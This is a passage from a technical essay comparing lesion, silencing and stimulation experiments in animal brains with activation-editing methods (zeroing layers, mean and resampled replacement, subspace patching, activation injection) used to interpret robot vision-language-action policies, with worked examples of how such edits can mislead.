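Rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water, and each developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, had already destroyed the motor cortex of rats trained on this kind of task. On their first day back, the rats still performed their individual sequences. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never acquired such sequences. According to Ölveczky (2015), the learning comparison involved 11 rats with lesions and 15 without. Kawai and colleagues suggest that motor cortex "tutors" circuits below the cortex, which can then run the skill without it.

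Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the forelimb area of motor cortex in five trained rats, on the side opposite the paw that each rat mainly used. The rats' timing became much worse and their paw movements erratic. Even a solution 25 times weaker than usual impaired one of the rats. The experimenters later destroyed this rat's motor cortex, and ten days after the surgery the rat performed the skill as it had before.

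Silencing tissue with muscimol for a few hours did more harm than the permanent lesions did, and the amount of tissue affected can't explain the difference. In earlier experiments, larger doses of muscimol had affected 4 to 14 cubic millimetres, whereas the lesions removed more than 23.

Stimulation had a similar effect. In five other rats, the experimenters switched on a light over motor cortex at the first press, for either 50 milliseconds or one second. The light was too weak to make a resting rat visibly move, but it disrupted the skill at both durations.

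The lesions show that circuits other than motor cortex can produce the timing of the presses, although a researcher who had only the drug and light experiments would probably conclude that motor cortex produces it. The rats probably did not relearn the skill after surgery, because they had no access to the lever for 5 to 10 days and then returned to their own individual movements. Otchy and colleagues think that the sudden change in motor cortex disrupted the circuits below it. They could only infer this in the rats, because nobody had mapped the circuits that produce the skill, so they turned to songbirds.

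### Following the disruption downstream

An adult male zebra finch sings much the same short sequence of syllables every time. The timing seems to come from HVC, a premotor area whose neurons fire in a fixed order. HVC receives excitatory input from a smaller area called Nif.

After the experimenters destroyed Nif on both sides in five finches, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were close to normal from the start. Five other finches received muscimol in Nif. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of a young bird just starting to learn. Birds without HVC sing in much the same way. To check that the drug hadn't leaked into HVC, the experimenters injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, and found that the songs didn't change.

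The lesioned birds might have sung just as badly during the first two days, had they sung at all. To find out, the experimenters implanted electrodes in another 11 birds and destroyed Nif on one side with a current while recording from HVC on the same side. They analysed the four birds that had lost more than 80% of that Nif. HVC's activity between songs fell immediately, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, the share of the lost activity that had returned after *t* hours was

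$$1 - e^{-t/3.4}$$

or 63% after 3.4 hours and 95% after about 10.

These birds started singing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first attempts sounded nothing like their usual song. By the second day, the song was reliably back to normal. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in recordings.

The birds in which the current destroyed more of Nif also showed larger changes in HVC. The correlation between lesion size and the similarity of HVC's activity to its old pattern was −0.91. This is good evidence that the loss of Nif's input, rather than the current itself, caused the disruption. The evidence about recovery is a little weaker because it comes from four birds that sang while they recovered, so practice may have helped. The birds with lesions on both sides had no such practice. Otchy and colleagues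 also mention an earlier experiment in which silencing Nif had no obvious effect on adult song, although they question the drug volumes it used.

### How a circuit can fail without losing its information

To explain the recovery, the team simulated HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons. Each group excites the next, so the order of the groups sets the timing of the song. Nif adds a fluctuating current to every neuron. In the model, a steady current *I* raises a neuron's voltage by *I* divided by its leak conductance *g*. For the average input from Nif, that is

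$$\Delta V = \frac{I}{g} = \frac{97\ \text{nA/cm}^2}{0.1\ \text{mS/cm}^2} \approx 1\ \text{mV}$$

A neuron fires when its voltage is 10 mV above rest, and Nif's average input provides about a tenth of that increase. Without this input, many neurons failed to fire, and the activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped before the end.

A chain is vulnerable to small losses because they compound. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 80 groups fires with probability *p* when its turn comes. The whole song succeeds with probability *p*⁸⁰, which is 92% at *p* = 0.999 and 20% at *p* = 0.98. At the lower value, the chain still contains the full sequence of the song but can't run it reliably.

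The researchers then added homeostasis, which made neurons easier to excite when they fired too little. The chain recovered about equally well whether this lowered the firing threshold, raised the neurons' electrical resistance or strengthened their inputs, and it needed no information about what the song should sound like. The model also predicted that songs would break off early and run slowly just after a lesion, and both happened in the birds. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery. Still, the model shows how removing a part can disrupt a behaviour at first even if that part contributes none of the information that determines the behaviour.

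### When silencing and lesions disagree

Lesions don't always show that motor cortex is dispensable. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) trained mice to reach for a food pellet, grab it and bring it to the mouth. On fewer than a fifth of trials, they silenced the sensorimotor cortex opposite the reaching paw by exciting its inhibitory neurons with light.

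When the light came on at the cue, the mice started a reach in 35 of 459 trials, compared with 3,675 of 3,692 ordinary trials. When the light came on during a reach, the paw froze after a short delay. The mice could still groom, and lick up food when they heard a cue, so the silencing had not paralysed them or stopped them from responding to sound. Silencing the sensorimotor cortex on the same side as the paw, the visual cortex or the frontal cortex had almost no effect on reaching.

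This deficit is too selective to be a general breakdown of movement. But the silencing could still have temporarily disabled a lower circuit that specifically produces reaches, much as silencing Nif disabled HVC. Guo and colleagues have the opposite worry about lesions, which give an animal time to find another way to do the task. They also note that lasting damage to the cortex makes freely moving animals worse at this kind of reaching, which suggests the cortex contributes to it.

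The tasks may account for much of the disagreement. Kawai and colleagues designed theirs to need no dexterity, whereas picking up a pellet does. *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) compared rats that had practised one sequence until it was automatic with rats that had to follow external cues, and found that the role of motor cortex also depends on how much flexibility the task demands. A heavily practised sequence leaves little to select, so an area that isn't needed for it may still help select actions when the animal has to choose.

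Narrower targets can also help. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced two sets of neurons that send signals to the striatum, in the basal ganglia. Silencing the neurons from motor cortex prevented rats from learning a skill but had no effect once they had learned it. Silencing those from the thalamus disrupted the learned skill, and the rats could not relearn it. Since the deficit lasted, it is unlikely to be a brief shock of the kind seen in HVC. But the thalamus could be supplying a steady drive that the striatum needs and can't replace.

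Recovery from a lesion doesn't prove that an area was permissive. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out that other circuits can take over an instructive area's role, and that animals can learn to use different cues. Lesions also have off-target effects. When Quintana and colleagues destroyed V1 in seven mice, the visual part of the thalamus on the same side lost many of its neurons. Any lasting deficit could be due to either loss.

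Quintana and colleagues designed their three-stage silencing test to avoid permanent damage, but it works only if the sustained silencing lasts long enough for other circuits to adjust. If a downstream area adjusted at the rate HVC did, it would recover only about a quarter of the way in an hour-long session and could lose that progress overnight. That didn't happen in their mice, but if the team had silenced an area like Nif on the same schedule, the animals might never have recovered, and the area would have looked indispensable.

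### How far a disturbance reaches

The experiments on Nif involve an off-target effect in a separate area. Disturbances also spread within the area that the experimenter is aiming at.

In 2009, neuroscientists imaged individual neurons during ICMS and found that even low currents activated a sparse scattering of cells, some of them millimetres from the electrode. The simple rule that the excited radius grows with the square root of the current suggests a ball of active neurons around the electrode instead. The current had probably excited axons within a few tens of micrometres of the tip, and the active cells were the ones these axons belonged to. Later imaging in mice showed that the pattern also changes with the frequency and duration of the pulses. An electrode's position therefore doesn't show which neurons it activates, and increasing the current may recruit new cells in no particular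 order of distance.

Optogenetic methods target cells more selectively, but their effects still spread. In two of Otchy and colleagues' rats, about 31% of neurons in the target region carried the light-sensitive protein, but about 69% of the recorded neurons responded to light. Sampling bias explains part of this gap, because the researchers noticed some very quiet neurons only when the light made them fire. The rest presumably comes from neurons that responded to other neurons.

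Li and colleagues tried several ways to confine silencing to a smaller patch of mouse cortex, and compared them at the strength that removed 90% of spikes at the centre. With most methods, the effect was still half as strong as at the centre more than a millimetre away. Putting the light-sensitive protein into only a small patch of inhibitory neurons reduced this distance to about 0.5 millimetres. Orange light illuminated 28 times as much tissue as blue light, but the silencing spread about equally far.

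The effect can even be the opposite of the one intended. When Li and colleagues weakly excited one type of inhibitory neuron, excitatory neurons in the middle layers became more active. The stimulated cells had probably shut down other inhibitory neurons that normally hold the excitatory ones back.

Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, looked at individual neurons near a silenced site. They silenced excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 while monkeys detected faint striped patterns, and recorded about 300 micrometres away. Of the 214 recordings that showed a significant effect:

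- 42.5% showed less activity at every level of contrast;
- 28.5% showed more activity for faint patterns and less for strong ones;
- 20.1% showed the reverse;
- 8.9% showed more activity at every level.

Stray light is an unlikely cause. The neighbouring neurons that fell silent took 93 milliseconds to do so, compared with 31 for neurons at the light. Neurons at the distant site were also unaffected when the screen was blank, although they should have carried the protein too. An experimenter who checked for spread only in a resting animal would have missed the problem.

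These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who mainly reported averages over many neurons. An average can fall even while some neurons become more active. The monkeys got consistently worse at the task only when the silencing reduced overall activity at both the target and the neighbouring site. When the neighbours' response was mixed, the change in behaviour was mixed too. Andrei and colleagues suggest that these mixed effects could explain why optogenetic experiments on monkeys have had such varied results.

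### Which of these problems a neural policy avoids

Many of these problems disappear when the controller is software, because an edit changes only the chosen numbers in a layer.

| Problem in a brain | How experimenters check for it | Counterpart in a neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| Light warms the tissue | They shine the same light on animals without the light-sensitive protein | None |
| A virus delivers the protein to only some neurons | They examine the tissue afterwards | None, because the edit changes every chosen value |
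| Current, drug or cold spreads | They record from nearby tissue, or inject the drug beside the target | None at the edited layer |
| A lesion cuts passing axons or damages the blood supply | They use toxins that spare passing axons | None |
| The animal notices the light or the cooling | They control which disturbed trials they reward | None directly, though later camera images show where the disturbed arm has gone |
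| Other areas suddenly lose their usual input | They record downstream, or compare silencing with a lesion | Later layers receive inputs unlike those in training |

The problem in the last row, which misled researchers about Nif, still applies in full. A network learns its weights while every layer is running, so later layers may fail after an edit either because it removed information about the choice or because they can't process what is left.

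A control disturbance helps separate these possibilities. On the physical robot arm, Grant and colleagues injected a random vector of the same size as the donor's activations. The arm performed the donor's task in none of 25 trials in one direction and one of 23 in the other, far fewer than with the real injection. Performing the donor's task therefore depended on the content of the injection and not just its size. This control can support a claim that an injection redirected the policy, but it is less useful when the policy simply stops working, since many unrelated edits can cause that.

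### What a collapse shows

Grant and colleagues also set whole layers to zero, one at a time. In GR00T, they did this in the diffusion transformer, which generates the model's actions.

| Model | Condition | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Undisturbed | 98.8% | 98.8% | 87.6% |
| X-VLA | Any one layer at zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Undisturbed | 93.6% | 95.6% | 77.2% |
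| GR00T N1.5 | Any one of 16 layers at zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | Undisturbed | 74.8% | 87.6% | 41.2% |
| SmolVLA | One expert layer at zero (average) | 71.0% | 76.5% | 19.2% |

Zeroing the full output of any of X-VLA's 24 layers reduces its success rate to 0%, so by the usual laboratory test every layer is necessary. But zeroing a layer's full output also erases the earlier layers' contributions. In a single transformer like X-VLA, doing this at every position would leave the later layers with almost no information about the scene, so we should expect a success rate of 0% whether or not the zeroed layer helps to select the action. If necessity located action selection, it would happen in all 24 layers, including the first, which has barely begun to combine the instruction with the images.

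Smaller edits to the same model do much less damage. Grant and colleagues removed individual sparse-autoencoder features from X-VLA. At almost every layer, this lowered the task success rate by at least 50 percentage points in fewer than 10% of feature-task combinations. In GR00T's diffusion transformer, the figure was 40% or more at most layers. Zeroing doesn't reveal this difference because it reduces both models' success rates to 0%.

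A finch that has lost Nif sings normally again within days, and comparing temporary with permanent loss revealed Nif's role. A policy with fixed weights never adjusts to a zeroed layer, so an experimenter can't make the same comparison without retraining the network and must instead get that information from the design of the edit.

### Where the edit goes in

Researchers edit activations with a hook, which is code that intercepts a module's output during the forward pass and can replace it. Two hooks on the "same layer" can amount to very different experiments.

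If a number in the residual stream enters a layer as 10, attention adds 3 and the MLP adds 2, it leaves as 15. A hook that zeroes the layer's full output leaves 0. One that zeroes only what the layer adds leaves 10, and one that zeroes only what the MLP adds leaves 13. SmolVLA received only this last, mildest kind of zeroing, so its higher success rates can't show whether its design makes it more robust than X-VLA.

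The hook also has to run at the right time. In π0.5's expert, it can act during all ten corrections or only some, and any recorded activations it injects should come from the matching correction. A hook can also miss its target, as seems to have happened with ACT. Before interpreting a null result, an experimenter should check that the edited values changed and that something downstream changed with them.

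How the experimenter writes the new values back also matters. Grant and colleagues passed activations through sparse autoencoders and put the reconstructions back into the policies. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 80% of episodes when the autoencoder handled each token separately, but in only 7% when it worked on the tokens' average. The collapse disappeared when the researchers wrote the reconstruction back as a residual instead of replacing the activations with it, so it doesn't show that the policy needs the differences between tokens.

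Even a nearly perfect replacement can make a policy fail. When the researchers averaged over π0.5's 50 action tokens, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoder's reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance in its input. The original OpenVLA chooses each movement from a set of discrete bins, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. Inserting an autoencoder at any layer except the last reduced OpenVLA's success to 0%.

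### What to put in place of the original values

Zero is only one possible replacement. An activation *h* can be split into its average over many episodes, μ, and its departure from that average in the current episode:

$$h = \mu + (h - \mu)$$

Zeroing removes both terms. Mean replacement sets *h* to μ, which keeps the usual level of activity but removes everything specific to the episode. Resampled replacement uses the value from another episode chosen at random, so the activity is realistic but doesn't match the current episode.

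The three replacements give different results in the toy policy, where half of the episodes call for the block at 10 cm, half call for the block at 30 cm, and the power signal is 1 in every episode.

| Replacement | Power signal | Selector's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The arm stops | The arm goes to 0 cm |
| Mean | No change | The arm goes to 20 cm |
| Resampled | No change | The arm goes to 10 cm or 30 cm, depending on the episode drawn |

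Zeroing makes the power signal look as important as the selector, while the other two replacements correctly show that the power signal carries no information about the choice. Homeostasis did roughly the same for HVC as those two replacements, restoring the level of activity the circuit needed without restoring any information Nif might have supplied. Muscimol in Nif corresponds to zeroing. Mean replacement would correspond to silencing Nif while giving HVC neurons a steady current equal to Nif's average input. If the song survived, Nif's moment-to-moment pattern would be unnecessary.

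Mean replacement has a weakness too, because it gives the relay an unfamiliar input. The selector's average output is (0.5, 0.5), which it never produces on its own, so the reach to 20 cm partly reflects how the relay handles that input.

Resampling avoids this at a single stage but can understate a part's importance. In half of the randomly drawn episodes, the correct block is the same as in the current one, so the arm would still reach the correct block half the time, even though the edit had removed all of the selector's information about the current episode. The experimenter can instead use donor episodes with the opposite choice, which turns the test into ordinary activation patching. Ideally, the donor and recipient match in everything else. If the objects are also in different places, a resampled layer may send the arm to the wrong spot because it carries the donor's object positions,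 even if it contributes nothing to the choice.

Using all three replacements tells us more than using any one alone. If zeroing a part affects the behavior but replacing it with its mean or a matched resampled value does not, the part is probably permissive. If resampling makes the arm complete a normal reach to the donor's object, the part carries information that can determine the choice, although it may still be a relay.

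### A direction that works for the wrong reason

An experimenter can avoid much of this damage by replacing a layer's activation along only one direction, or a small set of directions called a subspace. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching a subspace can produce the expected change in behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, one that the undisturbed network doesn't use for the task.

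A small extension of the toy policy shows how. Suppose that one layer has three units, *a*, *b* and *c*, and that the arm goes to

$$x = c + 2b$$

Unit *c* normally holds the target coordinate. Unit *a* holds a copy that nothing downstream reads, so *a* is a null dimension. Unit *b* can move the arm but is always 0. In the recipient episode the state (*a*, *b*, *c*) is (10, 0, 10), and in the donor episode it is (30, 0, 30).

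Now patch only the direction in which *a* and *b* rise together, (1, 1, 0). The donor and recipient differ by (20, 0, 20), and the part of this difference that lies along the patched direction is (10, 10, 0). Adding it to the recipient's state gives (20, 10, 10), so the arm goes to

$$x = 10 + 2 \times 10 = 30$$

The arm reaches the donor's block exactly, even though the experimenter never touched *c*, where the policy stores its target in every ordinary episode. The patch read the donor's target from *a*, which has no influence, and wrote it into *b*, which normally carries no information. The exact reach therefore doesn't show that the patch found where the policy normally stores its target.

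One check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect anything downstream. Here that part is *a*, and removing it leaves only *b*. Because *b* is 0 in both episodes, patching it leaves the arm at 10 cm. If the direction had combined *a* and *c* instead, removing *a* would not have changed the effect.

Makelov and colleagues found such illusions in language models, both when the models worked out which person a sentence refers to and when they recalled facts. They did not reject subspace patching, and gave an example in which it worked properly. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Their reply weakens the case that the problem is common, and means that failing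 the check above isn't conclusive. The arithmetic in the earlier example still holds, so correct behaviour is compatible with the wrong location.

Injecting a whole layer avoids this error, because it sets *b* to the donor's recorded value of 0 and moves the arm through *c*. Adding the recorded difference between donor and recipient, (20, 0, 20), also avoids it, because it leaves *b* unchanged. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for whichever direction changes the behaviour most, since the search does not favour the pathway that the policy normally uses.

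## Checking whether the disturbed state is one the system ever reaches

The patch in the last example moved the arm by raising unit *b* to 10, although *b* is 0 in every ordinary episode. The policy responds to that value, but the response doesn't show how the policy works when nobody intervenes. An experimenter therefore needs to know whether a disturbance puts the system in a state it also reaches on its own and, if not, whether the difference matters.

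### The region that natural activity occupies

Neurons influence one another and share inputs, so they can't all vary independently. As a result, natural activity fills only a small region of the space that has one axis per neuron. If two neurons always fire together, for example, the state stays close to a diagonal line in the plane of their two axes.

Stimulation can easily break such relations. If a current drives only one of these two neurons, the state leaves the line. The review *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes "within-manifold" disturbances, which keep activity consistent with a circuit's natural patterns, as an emerging challenge for neuroscientists.

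### A large push that left the reach alone

O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues, in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, a preprint from December 2022 that does not appear to have a journal version, measured how far stimulation moves the state of a monkey's motor cortex. They wanted to choose between three accounts of how that state evolves:

- In a reservoir, the circuit can produce many different patterns at once, so a push in almost any direction should set off long and complicated changes.
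- In a subspace-structured network, what happens next depends on a few directions only. A push along those directions should last, and any other push should fade.
- In a path-following network, other areas hold the activity to a set path, so every push should fade quickly.

Two monkeys waited for a go signal and then reached for one of four targets. On random trials, the experimenters shone light on M1 or premotor cortex for 200 milliseconds, which activated the excitatory neurons there. The light came on at one of five moments, the earliest before the trial and the latest around the start of the reach. Over many sessions, the experimenters recorded 205 to 246 neurons around each of four stimulation sites. At each site, 16 to 18 dimensions captured most of the task-related activity.

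The team defined the span of the task activity as the largest distance between any two states on ordinary trials. The light moved the state further than this. When the light went off, the displacement shrank rapidly, and the reaches followed their usual paths whatever the timing of the light. The only effect on behaviour was that reaches started slightly later when the light reached premotor cortex around the go signal. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) found that planning activity in mice can also withstand large disturbances, in this case the silencing of one hemisphere.

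The light also shifted the state by the same amount and in the same direction for every reach and at every moment. O'Shea and colleagues could reproduce the stimulated activity by adding one fixed pattern to the ordinary activity. The states for different reaches therefore kept their positions relative to one another.

The result counts against a reservoir, but light can still move a monkey's arm. *Forelimb movements evoked by optogenetic stimulation of the macaque motor cortex* reports arm movements that other experimenters evoked this way, and O'Shea and colleagues think that a pure shift is probably a special case.

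### Activity that varies without affecting what follows

The light pushed the state along the directions in which activity varies most during reaching, more than chance would predict. A standard model fitted to the ordinary trials predicted that such a push would fade slowly, as natural activity does, but the actual push faded quickly.

An invented circuit with two quantities shows how this can happen. At each step,

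$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = 3\,p_t$$

Here *q* varies more than three times as much as *p*, so an experimenter who looks for the main direction of activity will find mostly *q*. But nothing in the circuit depends on *q*. If the experimenter adds 10 to *q*, the change is gone at the next step, but if they add 1 to *p*, about a third of the change remains ten steps later and *q* has changed too. If the muscles also respond only to *p*, then *q* is a null dimension.

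O'Shea and colleagues also distinguish the task activity space, where activity varies most, from the task dynamics space, where a change affects what happens next. *Relating circuit dynamics to computation* makes the general point that a small change along one dimension may matter more to a computation than a large change along another.

To explain why motor cortex might work this way, the team simulated networks of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units. They confined the slow activity that produces a reach to a randomly chosen subspace with one dimension for every hundred units, and fitted the networks to trials without stimulation. When they excited random excitatory units, the simulated activity made the same kind of large, brief excursion as the real activity.

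In these networks, exciting the excitatory units quickly raises the activity of both kinds of unit. Excitation and inhibition then cancel, and the joint rise fades. Ordinary inputs cause the same joint rise, which is why activity varies so much in that direction during normal reaches. Very little of a random push falls in the task dynamics space. If that space has *K* of the network's *N* dimensions, its expected share of the push's length is

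$$\sqrt{K/N} = \sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$$

The distance between a disturbed state and the natural ones is therefore a poor guide to how much the disturbance will change behaviour.

### Current that pulls different reaches together

The team used ICMS in two other monkeys performing the same task. They delivered 333 pulses per second, usually for 200 milliseconds, at 20 to 160 µA. In some of the 21 sessions, mostly those in M1, the current visibly bent the hand's path.

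Like the light, the current shifted all states by the same amount. In many sessions, it also drew the states for different reaches towards a single point. Suppose the states for a left and a right reach lie at −4 and 4 on some axis. A shift along another axis leaves them 8 apart, but a contraction that moves them to −2 and 2 halves that distance, so it must change the activity that distinguishes the two reaches.

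The team measured contraction by dividing the variance of the stimulated states by the variance of the ordinary ones, which gives 4/16, or 0.25, in this example. In the M1 sessions (11 with current and one with light), stronger contraction went with a larger change in the hand's velocity. Contraction accounted for about 63% of the variation between sessions, while the length of the overall displacement did not predict the change in velocity. In premotor cortex, the relation between contraction and behaviour was not statistically significant.

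O'Shea and colleagues conclude that stimulation alters a reach only to the extent that it alters the state within the task dynamics space. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across 12 sessions with different currents and electrode positions. A stronger current might contract the recorded activity and, separately, drive the muscles through passing axons. The length of the displacement did not predict the effect on the reach, which is somewhat reassuring because a stronger current should presumably have increased that length too. The direct test would be to aim the current along a chosen direction in the task dynamics space, which the team did not do.

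A second result supports the subspace account over path-following. The contraction lasted for hundreds of milliseconds after the current stopped. A model fitted only to ordinary trials predicted much of how the contracted states then evolved, which would be surprising if other areas simply forced the activity back onto its path.

Contraction may also explain hijacking. When a current pulls every state towards one point, the site's output depends less on what the monkey was about to do, and the arm goes to much the same posture each time. The posture then shows what the site does in a state that the current imposed and that the site may never enter during a natural movement.

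### How copying natural values can produce an unnatural state

An experimenter who works on a model can leave the natural region without adding anything artificial, simply by combining numbers from two natural states. Satchel Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for coordinate patching, in which an experimenter copies some of a layer's numbers from one run into another. (Satchel Grant is not the Bryce Grant of the six-policy injection study.)

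Suppose that a layer has two units and that its natural states fill a circle of radius *r* around the origin. The states (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on the edge. If the experimenter takes the first number from one and the second from the other, the result is (*r*, *r*), and its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

If the natural states fill a circle of radius 10, (10, 0) and (0, 10) combine into (10, 10), which is 14.1 from the centre and well outside the circle. States closer to the centre can combine into one that is still inside. For example, (6, 0) and (0, 6) give (6, 6), at a distance of 8.5. But with enough pairs, some combinations will fall outside. This is true of every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, because only in such a box can each unit take any of its values regardless of the others.

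The divergent-representations paper also reports that three common methods moved activations measurably away from natural activity: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. The shifts occurred even where the edits had the intended effect on behaviour.

Bryce Grant and colleagues did something close to coordinate patching in π0.5. They identified the 20 of the 1,024 numbers at layer 17 of the action expert that best distinguished four tasks, and injected only those. Injecting all 1,024 numbers reduced success on the recipient's task to zero in four of five task pairs. Injecting just the 20 left it at 100% in three pairs and 67% in another. Injecting 15 numbers related to the direction of the hand's movement gave the same pattern.

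They interpret this as evidence that the layer represents the goal separately from the movement. But those 20 numbers may instead be like *q* in the invented circuit, which differs between tasks but hardly affects the later computation. The other 1,004 numbers still came from the recipient, so the mixed state may also have been one that π0.5 never produces. A weak effect in such a state is little evidence of what the 20 numbers normally do.

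### Harmless and harmful departures

Leaving the natural region doesn't always spoil an experiment. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the state *h* by a matrix of weights *W*, and that the edit adds a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and every later step is the same as without the edit. Satchel Grant and colleagues consider such a departure harmless to claims about the computation as a whole. It can still undermine a claim about one of the weights, because the individual products have changed even though their sum hasn't.

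A departure can also be harmless if later layers use only a coarse property of the state. Suppose two numbers in the state normally rise together, and later layers use only the sign of the second. The state (9, 2) may never occur naturally, but it produces the same output as (9, 8), which does occur.

The harmful cases are those in which the unnatural state activates a pathway that is normally silent. The dormant unit *b* was one example, but there the experimenter patched an oddly chosen direction. Satchel Grant and colleagues show that an ordinary average can cause the same problem. In their small network, the natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network answers A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. One of those units computes

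$$u = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

which is 0 in all four natural states. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and *u* rises to 0.5. The other two hidden units remain at 0, so the network now answers A entirely because of a unit that plays no part in any natural A. The experimenter sees exactly the predicted answer and has no reason to suspect anything.

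An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network has a third possible answer, C, and a separate context signal. After the same edit, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, it never answers C when the signal is below 1. An experimenter who tested the edit only with signals below 0.75 would think it had no side effects. Ruling out such dormant changes completely would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

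The effect of a disturbance on a brain can similarly depend on the task. Zheng, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Continuous sensorimotor transformation enhances robustness of neural dynamics to perturbation*, stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys as they prepared to reach. The stimulation delayed reaches to a stationary target but not reaches to intercept a moving one. Testing only the moving target would have missed this effect.

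### Measuring how far the injected activations were from natural ones

To check whether a state is unnatural, an experimenter needs a suitable measure of distance. A change of 5 is tiny for a unit that normally varies by hundreds and huge for one that hardly varies. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account, and also takes account of which units vary together:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

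Here μ is the average natural state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The state (1, 1) then has a distance of 1.0 and the state (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5, although both are the same straight-line distance from the mean.

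Bryce Grant and colleagues fitted a mean μ and covariance Σ to the natural activations of π0.5's action expert on six LIBERO-Goal tasks, using 8,000 samples per layer. They then measured the activations they injected from the other four tasks and compared them with held-out natural samples. They repeated the comparison with those four donor tasks included in the fit.

| Layer | Donor tasks in the fit? | Mean distance, natural | Mean distance, injected | Injected samples within the range of 95% of natural ones |
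|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 18.0 | 46.9 | 0.4% |
| 16 | Yes | 20.0 | 32.9 | 9.1% |
| 17 | No | 16.7 | 34.4 | 6.5% |
| 17 | Yes | 17.9 | 24.8 | 38.9% |

Bryce Grant and colleagues recorded the injected activations in donor episodes without any intervention, so π0.5 reaches these states by itself. They still describe the activations as off-distribution by construction, and the distance of 46.9 seems large. Much of that distance comes from comparing four tasks with six different ones, which is why it shrinks when the fit includes the donor tasks. Some of the rest may be due to the Gaussian fit, which describes a single elliptical cloud, whereas the activations for ten tasks may form several.

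Neuroscientists also find it hard to decide which neural activity counts as natural. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded from M1 while macaques tracked a changing target force. The task had a single external degree of freedom, but the activity moved between many dimensions and was much higher-dimensional than researchers had traditionally assumed. An estimate of the natural region based on one simple task, such as reaching for a few targets, may therefore be much too small.

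### What random directions rule out

Bryce Grant and colleagues tested whether any strong disturbance makes the policy fall back on a familiar movement that happens to resemble the donor's. They replaced the donor's activations with random vectors of the same length at the same two layers, drawing a new random direction in every forward pass.

In the first 50 episodes, 22% of the movements resembled the donor's, 42% resembled the recipient's and 36% were ambiguous. Counting each episode for whichever movement it resembled more, however slightly, gave an override rate of 50%, the rate expected by chance. The average cosine with each movement was close to zero, so the arm was moving in directions unrelated to either task.

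They later ran 200 more episodes with the recipient's own instruction. The override rate was 48% on LIBERO-Goal and 43% on LIBERO-Object. π0.5 completed the recipient's task in 30% of the LIBERO-Goal episodes and none of the LIBERO-Object episodes, compared with 95% and 92% without injection. The 30% is surprisingly high for a policy whose last two layers contain noise. The injection may have ended when the donor's recording ran out, allowing π0.5 to finish the task without it.

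On the physical robot arm, a UR10e, random vectors almost never produced the donor's task, and the arm moved incoherently.

Bryce Grant and colleagues report that the random vectors were at least as far from the natural activations as the donor's activations were. Distance from the natural region therefore can't by itself explain why the arm followed the donor, so the content of the injected activations has to matter. This conclusion is sound, and the physical experiment makes it more convincing.

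It is a fairly weak test of anything more specific, because vectors of the same length need not have the same influence. Suppose the motor commands depend on only 20 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions. A random vector would have only about 14% of its length in those 20 (the square root of 20/1,024), and the donor's activations could have far more. Like the light in O'Shea and colleagues' experiment, the random vector could cause a large disturbance and still do little to steer the motor commands in a consistent direction. It did more damage than the light because it replaced the policy's own activations, whereas the light added to the monkey's neural activity.

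The random vectors also changed direction in every forward pass, so whatever pushes they gave the arm would tend to cancel out. The donor's recording could push it the same way for many steps. Three further controls would help to separate these differences:

- **A fixed random direction**, held for the whole episode, would be as persistent as the donor's recording.
- **Random vectors with the natural mean and covariance** would look natural by the Mahalanobis measure, but would not contain any particular plan.
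- **Activations from a third task** should make the arm perform the third task.

If realistic random vectors also failed to produce a coherent movement, that would show that the override requires a specific recorded plan as well as realistic activity.

### Natural activations in a scene where they never occur

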